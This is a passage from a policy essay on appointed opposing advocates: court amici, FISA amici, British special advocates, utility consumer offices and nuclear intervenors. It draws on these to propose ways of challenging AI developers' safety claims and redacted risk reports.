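Morrison discusses about 40 Supreme Court cases in which the justices appointed an amicus because the parties agreed on a legal question. He lists another 25 with appointments for other reasons, such as a party having no lawyer or failing to file a brief. He builds on two earlier studies. Brian Goldman asked in a 2011 *Stanford Law Review* article whether the Court should appoint anyone to defend an abandoned decision. Katherine Shaw found in a 2016 *Cornell Law Review* article that most appointments went to the justices' former clerks, often for their first argument before the Court.

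Six of Morrison's 40 cases were challenges to the constitutionality of a statute, and the appointed lawyer lost all six. In four of them the federal government had sided with the challenger, and in the other two the party that had won in the lower court did not appear. A position that the government's own lawyers have given up is often weak, so the losses don't show that the appointed lawyers argued badly. If a good brief tripled a position's chance of winning from 5% to 15%, the lawyer would still lose 85% of the time.

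A win is also hard to interpret, since the eight judges who sided with Coleman might have voted the same way without him. Measuring the effect of an appointment would require knowing how the same judges would have ruled if nobody had argued the abandoned side. In *Moon Seals*, the ruling might well have been the same. Judge Gregory Phillips, who wrote *Moore*, had already defended it in an earlier published opinion in the case, so his colleagues knew the main arguments before Yarger filed anything.

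An amicus can affect a decision without changing who wins, and a count of wins leaves out that effect. The judges may write a narrower opinion because of a problem the amicus raised, or answer an objection that would otherwise have caused difficulty for later courts. Yarger at least made the majority explain its reading of "resentence" and "or".

An amicus with an assigned position objects whether or not the ruling is sound, so d and f are both 100% in the formula for interpreting a challenger's objection. The objection alone therefore gives the judges no evidence about whether the ruling is sound. Its value is in the arguments, which judges can usually assess for themselves when the question is one of law.

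### When prosecutors drop their own case

The government can also ask a judge to end a prosecution it started. Rule 48(a) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires "leave of court" for this, meaning the judge's approval. The defendant usually welcomes the request, so neither side opposes it, and some judges have sought help from outside lawyers. But even a judge who finds the government's reasons improper has no practical way to make it prosecute.

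Michael Flynn, President Trump's first national security adviser, pleaded guilty in 2017 to lying to the FBI. In May 2020 the Justice Department asked to drop the case. Judge Emmet Sullivan of the federal district court in Washington appointed John Gleeson, a retired federal judge, to argue against the request. Gleeson argued that the department's reasons were a pretext for helping an ally of the president. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ordered Sullivan to dismiss the case, but the full court reversed the panel by eight votes to two and let him consider the request first. Trump pardoned Flynn in November, and Sullivan dismissed the case as moot the next month, so no court decided whether Gleeson was right.

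In February 2025 the Justice Department asked to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York, while keeping the right to bring them again. It said the prosecution was interfering with his ability to help with immigration enforcement. Judge Dale Ho appointed Paul Clement to advise him, without telling him which side to take. Clement recommended dismissing the charges permanently, because a mayor who could face them again at any time would be under pressure to please the administration. Ho could not force the department to continue the prosecution, but in April he dismissed the charges permanently.

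Clement's appointment in the Adams case is perhaps the most likely of these to have affected the result. Both parties had asked for a dismissal that would allow the charges to be brought again, and he gave Ho a reasoned alternative. His recommendation to dismiss also carried more weight because Ho had not assigned him that position. Ho might still have reached the same decision without him.

#### The January 6 convictions

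In April 2026 the Justice Department asked the D.C. Circuit to vacate the convictions of leaders and members of the Proud Boys and Oath Keepers, two far-right groups that took part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. Trump had commuted their sentences but not pardoned them. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman who had led the prosecution in Trump's second impeachment, asked the court to appoint someone to oppose the request (Raskin, 2026, *Motion of Representative Jamie Raskin for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief*).

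Raskin argued in his brief that prosecutors' freedom to drop a pending case does not extend to undoing a jury's verdict. He pointed out that the government had not claimed any error in the trials, and he suspected that it wanted to give the defendants what the president had withheld from them in his pardons. On May 21 the court accepted the brief and vacated the convictions in the same two-page order, Law&Crime reported. The court sent the cases back to the trial judges, who still had to decide whether to dismiss the charges.

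Judge Timothy Kelly dismissed the Proud Boys' case on July 10. Again, no one opposed the government's motion (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Judge tosses remnants of Proud Boys seditious conspiracy case* (2026) reports that Kelly saw no basis for preserving the convictions after Trump's clemency, and stressed that he was not endorsing the government's decision.

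Judge Amit Mehta first asked prosecutors for detailed reasons for dismissing the Oath Keepers' case, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. They answered that the president had ordered them to drop all pending January 6 cases, and that judges could no longer effectively imprison the defendants. Mehta "reluctantly" granted their motion on August 4 (*United States v. Rhodes*, D.D.C. 2026). He strongly disagreed with the decision but concluded that prosecutors had the authority to make it (Goudsward, Shakil and Ward, 2026).

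A court-appointed lawyer might have made Raskin's arguments with less of a political stake. The result probably would have been the same, because Mehta already disagreed with the government but thought he lacked the power to act on that disagreement.

### *Trump v. Internal Revenue Service*

In January 2026 Trump, two of his sons and their company sued the IRS and the Treasury for at least $10 billion, because an IRS contractor's employee had leaked their tax information. Trump controlled the agencies he was suing. In other lawsuits over the same leaks, the Justice Department had argued that plaintiffs sued too late or overstated their damages, and that the government was not liable for what a contractor's employee did. It filed no defence in Trump's case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Trump v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026).

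The government had possible defences. The law gives a plaintiff two years to sue after discovering such a leak, and Trump's lawyer had appeared at the leaker's plea hearing two years and three months before Trump sued. Newspapers later reported that IRS officials had written a 25-page memorandum of possible defences.

In April Judge Kathleen Williams ordered the two sides to explain whether they were really opposed to each other. She also appointed lawyers from three firms to help her identify the law on that question, including Gleeson and Donald Verrilli, another former solicitor general (Martínez-Cid, 2026, *Judge Williams Appoints Amici in Trump v. IRS*). In February a tax lawyer had suggested that appointed lawyers defend the IRS (Townsend, 2026, *Judge in Trump Return Disclosure Damages Mega-Suit Appoints Amicus*), but Williams gave them a narrower job.

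The appointed lawyers filed their memorandum on May 14. Trump dropped the suit on May 18, before either party had answered Williams's question. A plaintiff can do this without the judge's permission if the defendant has not yet responded. The Justice Department then announced a settlement that included a $1.776 billion fund for people who claimed that earlier administrations had used the legal system against them. The acting attorney general told Congress that, because of the dismissal, there was no judge to review the agreement.

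Volunteers then opposed the dismissal. On May 27, 35 former federal judges asked Williams to set it aside, arguing that the two sides had colluded. Twenty-three state attorneys general followed in June with their *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Trump's lawyers replied that the former judges had political motives and had shown no earlier interest in the case.

On July 13 Williams found that the parties had not been genuine opponents and had used the suit to give legal cover to a settlement with no viable basis. Trump had ended the dispute over the leak by dismissing the suit, but she could still punish misuse of the court. She referred one of his lawyers to the Florida Bar and restricted another's practice in the district. She barred the parties from citing the agreement in official proceedings as evidence that they had settled the case. Law&Crime reported that she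 also granted the volunteers reimbursement.

The former judges, rather than the lawyers Williams appointed, have defended her ruling on appeal, in a case Accounting Today lists as *Trump v. Thirty-Five Former Federal Judges*. The Justice Department entered the appeal in support of Trump. According to Litman's hostile commentary, *The DOJ Parachutes Into the Slush Fund Case*, the department argued that the two sides were real opponents because Trump accepted far less than the $10 billion he had demanded, and that Williams lost her authority when he dropped the suit.

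On September 29 a three-judge panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, refused to suspend the sanctions during the appeal, which was the only question before it. The panel said the sanctioned parties had offered no evidence that the settlement was not collusive, according to Scripps News' *Appeals court rejects bid to block sanctions*. NDTV Profit's *Trump Fails To Halt Judge's 'Bad Faith' Penalty* notes that one of the three judges was a Trump appointee. The government has since asked the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the order barring use of the agreement, according to Law360's *Gov't Urges 11th Circ. To Lift Sanctions Over Trump-IRS Deal*.

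The appointed lawyers did what Williams asked, but four days later the lawsuit had ended, so she could no longer dismiss it. The volunteers could raise collusion because nobody had limited them to one legal question. But they were not chosen for their independence, and a judge cannot count on 35 former colleagues volunteering.

### The case-or-controversy objection

Article III of the Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies", which normally means disputes between opponents who each have something to lose. If the government agrees with the person suing it, there may be nothing left for the court to decide. An amicus has no stake in the outcome, so appointing one cannot create a dispute between the parties.

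When the government agrees with its opponent about the law, the two may still disagree about what the government will do. Edith Windsor sued for a refund of about $365,000 in estate tax, which she owed only because federal law did not recognise her marriage to a woman. The Obama administration agreed that the law was unconstitutional but refused to pay until the Supreme Court ruled it so. The House of Representatives intervened to defend the law. The justices appointed an amicus to argue that they had no power to decide the case, but five of them rejected that argument and struck down the law in *United States v. Windsor* (2013). If they had refused to decide, Windsor would have been worse off than if the government had defended the law.

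Justice Antonin Scalia, joined on this point by two other justices, wrote in dissent that the Court had no live dispute to resolve once the government agreed with Windsor. He would still have let her keep the refund she had won in the trial court. Morrison finds this hard to reconcile with the dissenters' theory, under which the trial court should not have ruled on the law either.

The Supreme Court has been inconsistent about whether it needs to hear from opposing sides before it rules. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), it established its power to strike down federal laws, though it had heard no argument for or against that power. In *Muskrat v. United States* (1911), it refused to rule on a law affecting Native American land and funds because the people with the opposing interest were not in the case.

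Morrison's answer depends on what the parties agree about. A court has to check its own jurisdiction whatever the parties say, so an amicus on that question is plainly useful. When they agree on the meaning of a statute, he usually favours a decision, since other people may be relying on the opposite reading and a later administration could change the government's position. For procedural rules, having an answer often matters more than which answer it is.

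Morrison is most reluctant to support such appointments when the parties agree that a federal statute is unconstitutional. He thinks the Court should have declined to decide *Seila Law*, because a president who wanted to test the limit on removing the agency's director could fire the director, who could then sue. He had filed a brief in the case saying so, and he discloses that he also preferred the dissent's view of the limit. His point is still a good one, because a court loses little by waiting if a real opponent is likely to appear. The Court expected one after *Hollingsworth*, when at least 20 other states had similar marriage laws and officials eager to defend them.

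### The party-presentation objection

American courts generally decide only the questions that the parties raise. A judge who appoints a lawyer to raise a new question may be taking over the case.

Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant, was convicted of encouraging people, for her own financial gain, to stay in the United States illegally. She appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Her lawyers argued that the law did not cover what she had done and that, if it did, it violated her own rights. The court invited three outside organisations to argue other points, including that the law was so broad that it restricted other people's protected speech. It then struck the law down for that reason. In 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* because the appeals judges had replaced the defendant's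 case with one of their own.

The decision did not end court appointments. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg attached to her opinion a list of recent cases in which the Supreme Court had appointed an amicus or asked for extra briefs, and distinguished them from what the Ninth Circuit had done. Yarger's appointment seems permissible by that standard. Moon Seals had argued from the start that *Moore* was wrong, so the question was already in the case and the court needed only someone to argue the other side. An appointment to examine jurisdiction is also easier to defend, because judges must do that even when no party raises the issue.

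Dropped prosecutions are harder. Under Rule 48(a), the judge must decide whether to allow the dismissal even when both sides agree to it. But the decision to prosecute belongs to the executive branch, and an amicus who urges the judge to refuse the dismissal can end up doing the prosecutor's job. Ho mostly avoided this problem by asking for advice and then changing only the terms of the dismissal.

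### What an amicus could argue about AI

None of the cases above concerned an AI safety claim, but in the lawsuit over Colorado's AI law, Judge Chung could have appointed an amicus before granting the pause that all three parties wanted. The amicus could have argued that the pause would harm people outside the case. The law was not due to take effect until June, so there was time for a short brief. The case for an appointment would have been stronger if the attorney general had declined to defend the law at all, because the judge would then have heard only from the law's opponents on whether it was constitutional.

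A lawyer could use public documents to argue several questions about AI laws. Does a duty to disclose safety information compel speech in violation of the First Amendment? Does a federal law override a state's rules for developers? Does California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk cover a risk report that leaves out unfavourable tests? A judge who has to approve a settlement between a state and a developer might also want someone to explain what the public would lose by it.

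Suppose California sues a developer for saying that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and a new attorney general then decides that the developer was right. An amicus could point out where the developer's published argument draws a conclusion that does not follow from its evidence. But the amicus could not say whether the testers had failed to bring out the model's full ability, because finding out would require access to the model and people who know how to test it. The amicus also could not normally demand the developer's records or call a witness.

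In the IRS case, an outsider needed only the transcript of a public hearing to see that Trump may have sued too late, but the corresponding facts about a model may be in test logs that only the developer holds. The judge could appoint an expert to run tests, or a special master to supervise access to confidential records, and let the amicus argue from the resulting evidence. That would take months, and if the state can drop the case, it might end before then.

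Most AI safety claims never reach a judge. A developer can release a model without a court's permission, and no court can appoint an amicus until someone sues.

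## Advocates created by statute for secret, rate and licensing cases

A legislature can create an opposing advocate before any lawsuit begins, and decide who qualifies, what they may see and who pays them without knowing which claims they will contest. Some of these advocates contest evidence that the government keeps secret. Others oppose companies that need a regulator's permission to raise their prices or build a plant.

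In the secret cases, the government argues its side, and the missing party is the person it wants to watch or deport, who cannot see the evidence and may not know that there is a case. In *Moon Seals*, by contrast, the lawyer replaced an absent public body. Advocates in the secret cases are relevant to AI because they have decades of experience with what goes wrong when someone has to argue about evidence that almost nobody may read.

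### The surveillance court's amici

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves US government wiretaps and searches for foreign intelligence. The Chief Justice picks its eleven judges from the federal district courts. According to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, a guide by the Washington privacy group EPIC, the target neither learns of the government's application nor gets a chance to answer it.

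In August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance, President Obama proposed that an adversary should challenge the government's position in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In 2015 Congress adopted a milder measure, 50 U.S.C. 1803(i), which requires the court to keep a list of at least five people who can serve as amici. They need expertise in privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field, and must be eligible for access to classified information. The court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists six lawyers and four technologists. The court added two of the lawyers in February 2026.

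A judge must appoint someone from the list when the court considers that an application presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless the judge finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. In any other case, the judge may appoint an amicus.

The amicus can read the application, earlier rulings and whatever else the court considers relevant to the assignment. The government can still withhold privileged material, as well as classified material if sharing it would harm national security. The amicus cannot tell the target anything. An amicus does not have to oppose the government. The court may want a privacy argument, or only an explanation of how a technology works. Fox News' *House passes reauthorization of FISA without warrant rule* notes that those on the list could argue for or against a wiretap.

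An advocate's work can start quickly. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *FISC Order Appointing Amicus Curiae* (2020) records that the government submitted draft documents on Friday, December 11. The court appointed an amicus the following Monday to address issues specified in the order.

#### What changed in 2024

Congress revised the system in April 2024 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The main addition concerns Section 702, the law allowing intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate court order for each target. The court must now appoint an amicus for its annual review of the rules for the whole programme, unless it finds that an appointment is inappropriate or would cause undue delay. It can also appoint several people to one case.

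The same act limited an amicus to the specific issues that the court identifies, according to the US Code text republished by CustomsMobile. The amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Designation of judges* show that Congress also inserted the words "of United States persons" after "civil liberties" in the list of things an amicus may argue for. The court was already setting the issues in 2020, so the limit on issues may make little practical difference. But an amicus who notices a different problem in the file now has no clear right to raise it.

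The act also requires the court to appoint separate attorneys to examine applications for electronic surveillance of Americans and describe any weaknesses in writing. These attorneys are closer to designated challengers, since they look at the evidence in ordinary cases and not just at new questions of law.

#### How often the court appoints someone

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments in 2024, shared among five people. It counts two people appointed to one case as two appointments, so the seven covered at most seven cases. The court received 352 applications that year, not counting the Section 702 reviews. It never found that an appointment would be inappropriate or too slow.

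The judges also scrutinized applications without an amicus. They modified 69 applications and refused 15 in part, and an amicus can have taken part in only a few of those. Counting only surveillance and search applications, the court modified or at least partly refused about 26% in 2024 and about 39% in 2025, when it refused three entirely (Department of Justice, 2026). The new reviewing attorneys may have contributed to the rise, but the totals can't show whether they did.

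The government has lost at least one case in which an amicus took part. In January 2025 the court considered an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique, appointed an amicus because the legal questions were new or significant, and refused the application for lack of probable cause. The judge might have refused it even without the amicus. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later released the opinion.

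The main gap is in cases that depend on facts. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the FBI had made at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had earlier given another American agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. The applications raised no novel question of law, so the rules did not call for an amicus. An amicus who read only the applications would probably have missed the problem anyway, because the missing facts were in the agencies' files.

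Secrecy also makes the amici hard to evaluate. According to press reports collected in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court approved another year of collection under Section 702 on March 17, 2026, but objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. The law gave the government until September 13 to release the opinion or a summary, but the opinion was still secret in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an amicus or the judge spotted the filters.

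Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, but the March order lets collection continue until March 2027. Unless Congress restores the law, the court may have no further programme to review, and the most important amicus duty Congress added in 2024 will have nothing to apply to.

### Britain's special advocates

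A British special advocate more openly takes one side. Parliament created the role in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Chahal v. United Kingdom* that a man facing deportation on national security grounds had no effective way to contest the case against him. One of the government's law officers, usually the Attorney General, appoints a security-cleared barrister to represent the interests of the person excluded from the closed hearing. The barrister reads the secret evidence, cross-examines the government's witnesses there, and argues that the government should disclose more. In 2013 the Justice and Security Act extended the role to ordinary civil lawsuits, such as claims that British officials were complicit in torture.

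Before reading the secret evidence, the special advocate can talk freely with the person and their usual lawyers. Afterwards, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them. The government learns of any request for permission and can object. The person can still write to the advocate, but the advocate can do little more than acknowledge the letter.

This is a severe handicap. Suppose the secret evidence is a report that a man met a bomb-maker in a café on a particular afternoon. He may have been in hospital that day, but the advocate cannot ask him where he was, because the question would reveal the allegation. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dealt with part of the problem in 2009 when it held in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. AF (No. 3)* that a person under a control order must be told enough about the allegations to give the special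 advocate effective instructions, even if the government wants to keep them secret.

A secret can be protected without banning contact between the advocate and the affected person. Canada's Security Intelligence Review Committee used security-cleared lawyers who could question that person even after seeing the secret file, provided they did not reveal its contents. This relied on the lawyers' skill in asking questions that did not disclose secret information, and British governments have been less willing to risk such a disclosure.

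Most of the special advocates then practising criticised the system in 2011, in their response to the government's Justice and Security Green Paper. Besides the contact rule, they complained that the government disclosed material late, that they could not in practice call their own evidence, and that they could not search earlier secret judgments. Government lawyers appear in these cases regularly and know the earlier rulings, while an advocate who is new to a point may not know that a judge has already decided it.

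Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge who had once presided over the immigration commission where special advocates began, reviewed the first five years of the 2013 act. His 2022 report recommended better training and support for the advocates and better access to closed judgments. An advocate with full clearance but no researcher and no index of past rulings is likely to overlook good arguments. A government can make the recommended changes without deciding how much secrecy is justified.

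### Secret evidence about AI systems

Developers redact evidence about their models from published risk reports for two different reasons. Details of a biological weapons test might help someone make a weapon, and details of a training method might help a competitor. Readers usually cannot check whether a particular deletion was necessary.

An advocate with clearance could read the full version. The British contact rule would do less damage here, because a member of the public has no alibi to offer and no special knowledge of the model. But the advocate would need expert help. A lawyer who reads that a model scored 40% on a virology test cannot judge whether that is alarming without asking a virologist, and the virologist has to see the questions. The rules should therefore let the advocate consult a group of cleared specialists after reading the evidence, which British special advocates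 have found hard to do.

Trade secrets call for lighter rules than intelligence sources do. In lawsuits between competitors, American and English courts already let outside lawyers and experts read confidential business documents if they promise not to share them, even with their own clients. A developer's commercial interest could justify requiring a similar promise.

The Carter Page applications show why the advocate should receive the underlying records. If the developer hands over its full risk report but not the test logs behind it, the advocate can check the reasoning but will not know about a test the developer left out. In the Pentagon's case, the advocate would need the risk scores the department records for Claude, not just a summary.

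British special advocates also argue for disclosure, and a legislature could copy that part of their job at little cost. A developer who had to defend each redaction against a cleared opponent, before a neutral decision-maker, would presumably make fewer of them. Other outsiders could then examine the material the advocate got published.

### Consumer advocates in rate cases

American states let many electricity companies operate as local monopolies, and a public utility commission decides what they may charge. A company that wants higher prices files an application showing its costs and the return it says its shareholders need. Suppose the increase would cost a million households $40 a year each. The company would gain $40 million a year, so it will hire good lawyers, but no household would sensibly spend more than $40 to stop the increase. The commission has its own staff, but they have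 to consider the company's financial health as well as its customers' bills.

Most states have dealt with this by creating an office to represent consumers, either as a separate agency or within the attorney general's office. Many of these offices date from the 1970s and 1980s, when energy prices rose sharply. The consumer advocate sends the company written questions, hires accountants and finance experts, and files testimony proposing a smaller increase. It can cross-examine the company's witnesses at the hearing and, if it loses, can usually appeal to the courts.

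In *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector*, Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) compared regulators' decisions in rate reviews in states with and without these offices. Regulators in states with an advocate tended to allow companies a lower return on shareholders' money and to treat households more favourably.

Even a small change in the allowed return is worth a lot of money. For a hypothetical company with $4 billion of shareholders' money invested, half a percentage point is worth $20 million a year, enough to fund a sizeable office several times over.

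However, states did not create these offices at random. A state whose voters were already angry about electricity prices was probably more likely to set one up, and its regulators might have been tougher on companies anyway. Comparing many rate reviews and allowing for other differences between states reduces this problem but does not remove it. Even if an advocate did lower a company's return, the decision was not necessarily better, since a company that earns too little may put off repairs. The study is still better evidence than a list of famous cases because it has a comparison group, and no similar study of court-appointed amici exists.

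Advocates can get results without winning at a hearing. Littlechild (2009), in *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida*, found that Florida's consumer advocate, the Office of Public Counsel, won a large part of the reductions in electricity prices by negotiating settlements with the companies. The companies presumably had reason to settle because the office could have taken them to a full hearing and then to court. An outside reviewer of an AI safety claim who can only write a letter has much less bargaining power.

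#### California pays groups that contribute

California has a standing consumer office too, the Public Advocates Office, which has its own budget and can demand information from utilities. The state also pays private groups that take part in the commission's cases. The best known is The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group in San Francisco.

A group that wants payment must give notice, normally within 30 days of the first procedural conference. It must also show financial hardship, which for a group means each member's stake is small compared with the cost of taking part. After the final decision, it has 60 days to submit a bill and show that it made a "substantial contribution", meaning that the commission adopted at least part of its factual, legal or policy argument. The commission sets the amount using market rates for lawyers and experts. The utility pays and then recovers the money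 from its customers.

The scheme brings in people whose views differ from the official advocate's, and it doesn't pay them merely for taking part. But because payment depends on persuading the commission, a group has less reason to make an argument that the commissioners dislike, even a correct one. Like any advocate paid to win, a group that finds nothing wrong after three months of study still has a reason to object. Groups must also cover their own costs until the commission decides, so small ones may stay out.

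A standing office receives its budget whether or not it objects, so its decision not to contest an application it has read is more reassuring than silence from a group that lacked the money to review it. The two schemes therefore work well together, with the office covering routine cases and outsiders raising points it has missed or prefers to avoid.

### Nuclear licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a reactor. Its staff examine the application, often for years, and send the company questions until they are satisfied or the company drops the application. They then publish a safety evaluation and an environmental review. By the time a hearing is held, the staff usually support the licence, so an opponent faces both the company and the agency's staff.

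The staff have contested the application at length, and the company has often changed it in response. But the staff made their objections before the hearing and now have a published conclusion to defend, so they are not the right people to point out anything they overlooked.

#### What an opponent must show

A person or group opposing a licence normally has 60 days from the official notice to ask for a hearing. It must show that the licence could harm it or its members, which is fairly easy for someone living within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor. It must also submit at least one acceptable "contention", a specific objection to the application.

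The contention has to identify the part of the application that is wrong, explain why, and cite supporting facts or expert opinion. It must concern something the NRC has to decide before it can issue the licence. For example, an opponent would have to say that the company used an outdated estimate of ground movement in a particular chapter, and name a geologist or a published study that gives a higher one. A general claim that the plant would be unsafe in an earthquake is not enough.

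A three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, decides whether to accept the contention. If it does, it holds a contested hearing on that point. The parties exchange documents and file written testimony, and in most cases the board members question the witnesses themselves.

The rules reduce false alarms by discouraging vague objections, but they also make real flaws harder to report. The deadline usually falls long before the staff finish their review, so the opponent must find the mistake in the company's own papers. Someone who needs confidential parts of the application typically has only ten days after the notice to ask for them. The NRC can accept later contentions, but the opponent must show good cause, such as important new information.

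The opponent also has to pay its own costs, because since the early 1990s Congress has barred the NRC from using its appropriations to pay intervenors.

Some opponents have succeeded despite all this. In 2012 a licensing board refused to approve a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because a French state-controlled utility wholly owned the applicant and federal law forbids foreign ownership. The opponents could make that case from public documents.

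A dispute about quality control at the Byron plant in Illinois required far more technical evidence. In January 1984 a board refused the plant an operating licence because it lacked confidence in the checks on contractors' work. The plant got its licence later that year, after more inspections and another hearing. The company might say its opponents caused an expensive delay for nothing, but the opponents could reply that nobody knew the work was sound until the inspectors went back.

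An agency that decides who may oppose a licence in its proceedings also largely decides who may challenge that licence in court. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Texas and a local business could not challenge a licence for storing nuclear waste because neither had become a party to the NRC's proceeding. The business had tried to join, but the NRC had rejected its contentions.

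#### Hearings without an opponent

Federal law requires a hearing before the NRC permits construction of a power reactor, even if nobody objects. In an uncontested hearing, the commissioners or a board question the company and the NRC staff. They ask whether the staff had enough information and did enough work to justify its conclusions, but they do not repeat the technical review.

This procedure is inquisitorial, and its weakness is that everyone who answers the questions wants the licence or has already recommended it. The commissioners can ask about a weak point only if they notice it themselves. All the new-reactor applications that reached this stage in the 2000s and 2010s passed it. This record suggests that the hearings seldom change the outcome, but it does not show that they were useless, because the staff may have fixed the serious problems beforehand.

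The NRC began holding uncontested hearings in writing in 2024, which saves time and probably loses little. The same year, Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the agency to revise its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy, and set a 25-month target for deciding certain applications to build at existing nuclear sites. The Act left the mandatory hearing in place.

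President Trump went further in a May 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC, telling the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to streamline its public hearings. He gave it nine months to propose new rules and until November 2026 to complete them.

Faster decisions have benefits, and an agency can shorten an uncontested hearing without silencing anyone. But if it halves the time for everyone in a contested hearing, it hurts a volunteer group that first saw the application last month much more than the company that spent years preparing it. An agency could save time without weakening the opposition by giving outsiders the documents earlier or paying for their experts, but neither the ADVANCE Act nor the executive order provided intervenors with money.

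### Trigger, access, budget and appeal

| Advocate | What starts the work | Access to evidence | Who pays | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance-court amicus | The court sees a new or significant legal question, or reviews a Section 702 programme | What the court considers relevant, within limits on classified material | The court may pay | None, though the court can refer a legal question upward |
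| UK special advocate | The government wants to rely on secret evidence | The secret evidence in the case, with little contact with the person afterwards | The government | The excluded person can usually appeal |
| Utility consumer advocate | A company files for new rates, and the office decides to oppose it | Written questions and company documents | The state, often through a charge on utilities | Usually yes |
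| Paid intervenor in California | A group joins a case | Written questions and company documents | The utility's customers, if the group contributes | Yes, after asking the commission to reconsider |
| Nuclear intervenor | A board accepts a specific objection | Documents relevant to the objection, with extra steps for confidential ones | The intervenor | Yes, if it became a party |

The surveillance court's amicus has access to secrets but little independence, because the judge decides whether to appoint one and what the amicus may discuss. The utility advocate can choose which cases to contest and appeal when it loses. For AI safety claims, a legislature would probably want to combine the access of a special advocate with the budget and freedom of a consumer office.

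Such an office would still need a pending decision to oppose. A utility cannot raise its rates, and a nuclear company cannot start building, until a regulator has ruled. An AI developer needs no such ruling and can release a model while its critics are still asking for documents. A legislature could change this without creating a full licensing system. It could require the developer to give the office its complete risk report and test logs 60 days before release, answer written questions, and publish a reply to any objection.

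The office could not stop the release, and a developer might ignore it, but whoever made the decision would have read an informed objection first. The office should also be able to raise new points after seeing the logs. If it had to name the exact flaw beforehand, as a nuclear intervenor usually must, it could contest only the mistakes the developer had already made visible.

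## Devil's advocates and official red teams in expert bodies

A consumer office or a special advocate exists only if a legislature creates it. An organisation can much more quickly appoint an employee or hire a team to argue against a proposal. The best-known example of such a challenger is the devil's advocate. Pope Sixtus V created the post in the late sixteenth century, and its holder had to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood, according to Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (2023), a history of American intelligence agencies' attempts to borrow the idea.

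A sincere dissenter objects because they think the proposal is wrong. An organisation can always assign someone to challenge a proposal, but it has sincere dissenters only if it happened to recruit some and they are willing to speak up.

Two camps that really disagree can also try an adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe this as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Each side says beforehand which results would move it towards the other's position, so neither can explain away an unwelcome result as easily.

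### Experiments on assigned dissent

Researchers in business schools ran many of the early experiments. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had MBA students in groups of four analyse a business case and recommend a strategy. In the devil's advocacy groups, two members wrote down a plan and its assumptions, the other two criticised it without offering an alternative, and the first pair revised it until all four could accept it. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the second pair instead built a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two pairs debated both plans before settling on one. The remaining groups discussed the case until they reached a consensus.

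Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions from both dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy above those from the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again and to accept the decision. This may matter to an organisation that needs the losing side to carry out the plan.

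Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either conflict method did significantly better than the average of their members. Consensus groups did not, so their discussions seem to have added little to what a typical member could have produced alone. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-advancing middle managers, and the conflict methods again did better.

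It is less clear which conflict method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found, in contrast to the earlier result, that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, though those groups took longer to finish their plans.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory research also compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with giving people an expert's plan and no criticism of it. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the plan alone, but dialectical inquiry showed no reliable advantage. This baseline is more useful for AI safety claims, because an official who reads a developer's risk report that no one has challenged is in much the same position as someone who has only the expert's plan.

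#### Assigned and sincere dissenters

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate. In one version the group knew that the advocate really held the assigned position, in another it knew that the advocate did not, and in the third it did not know what the advocate believed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, as measured by the number and quality of the solutions people came up with.

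Surprisingly, even an advocate who believed the assigned position, and was known by the group to believe it, did less to stimulate good thinking than someone who simply disagreed. The label itself seems to make dissent somewhat less effective. A manager who has a real critic on staff should probably let them criticise without assigning them a role.

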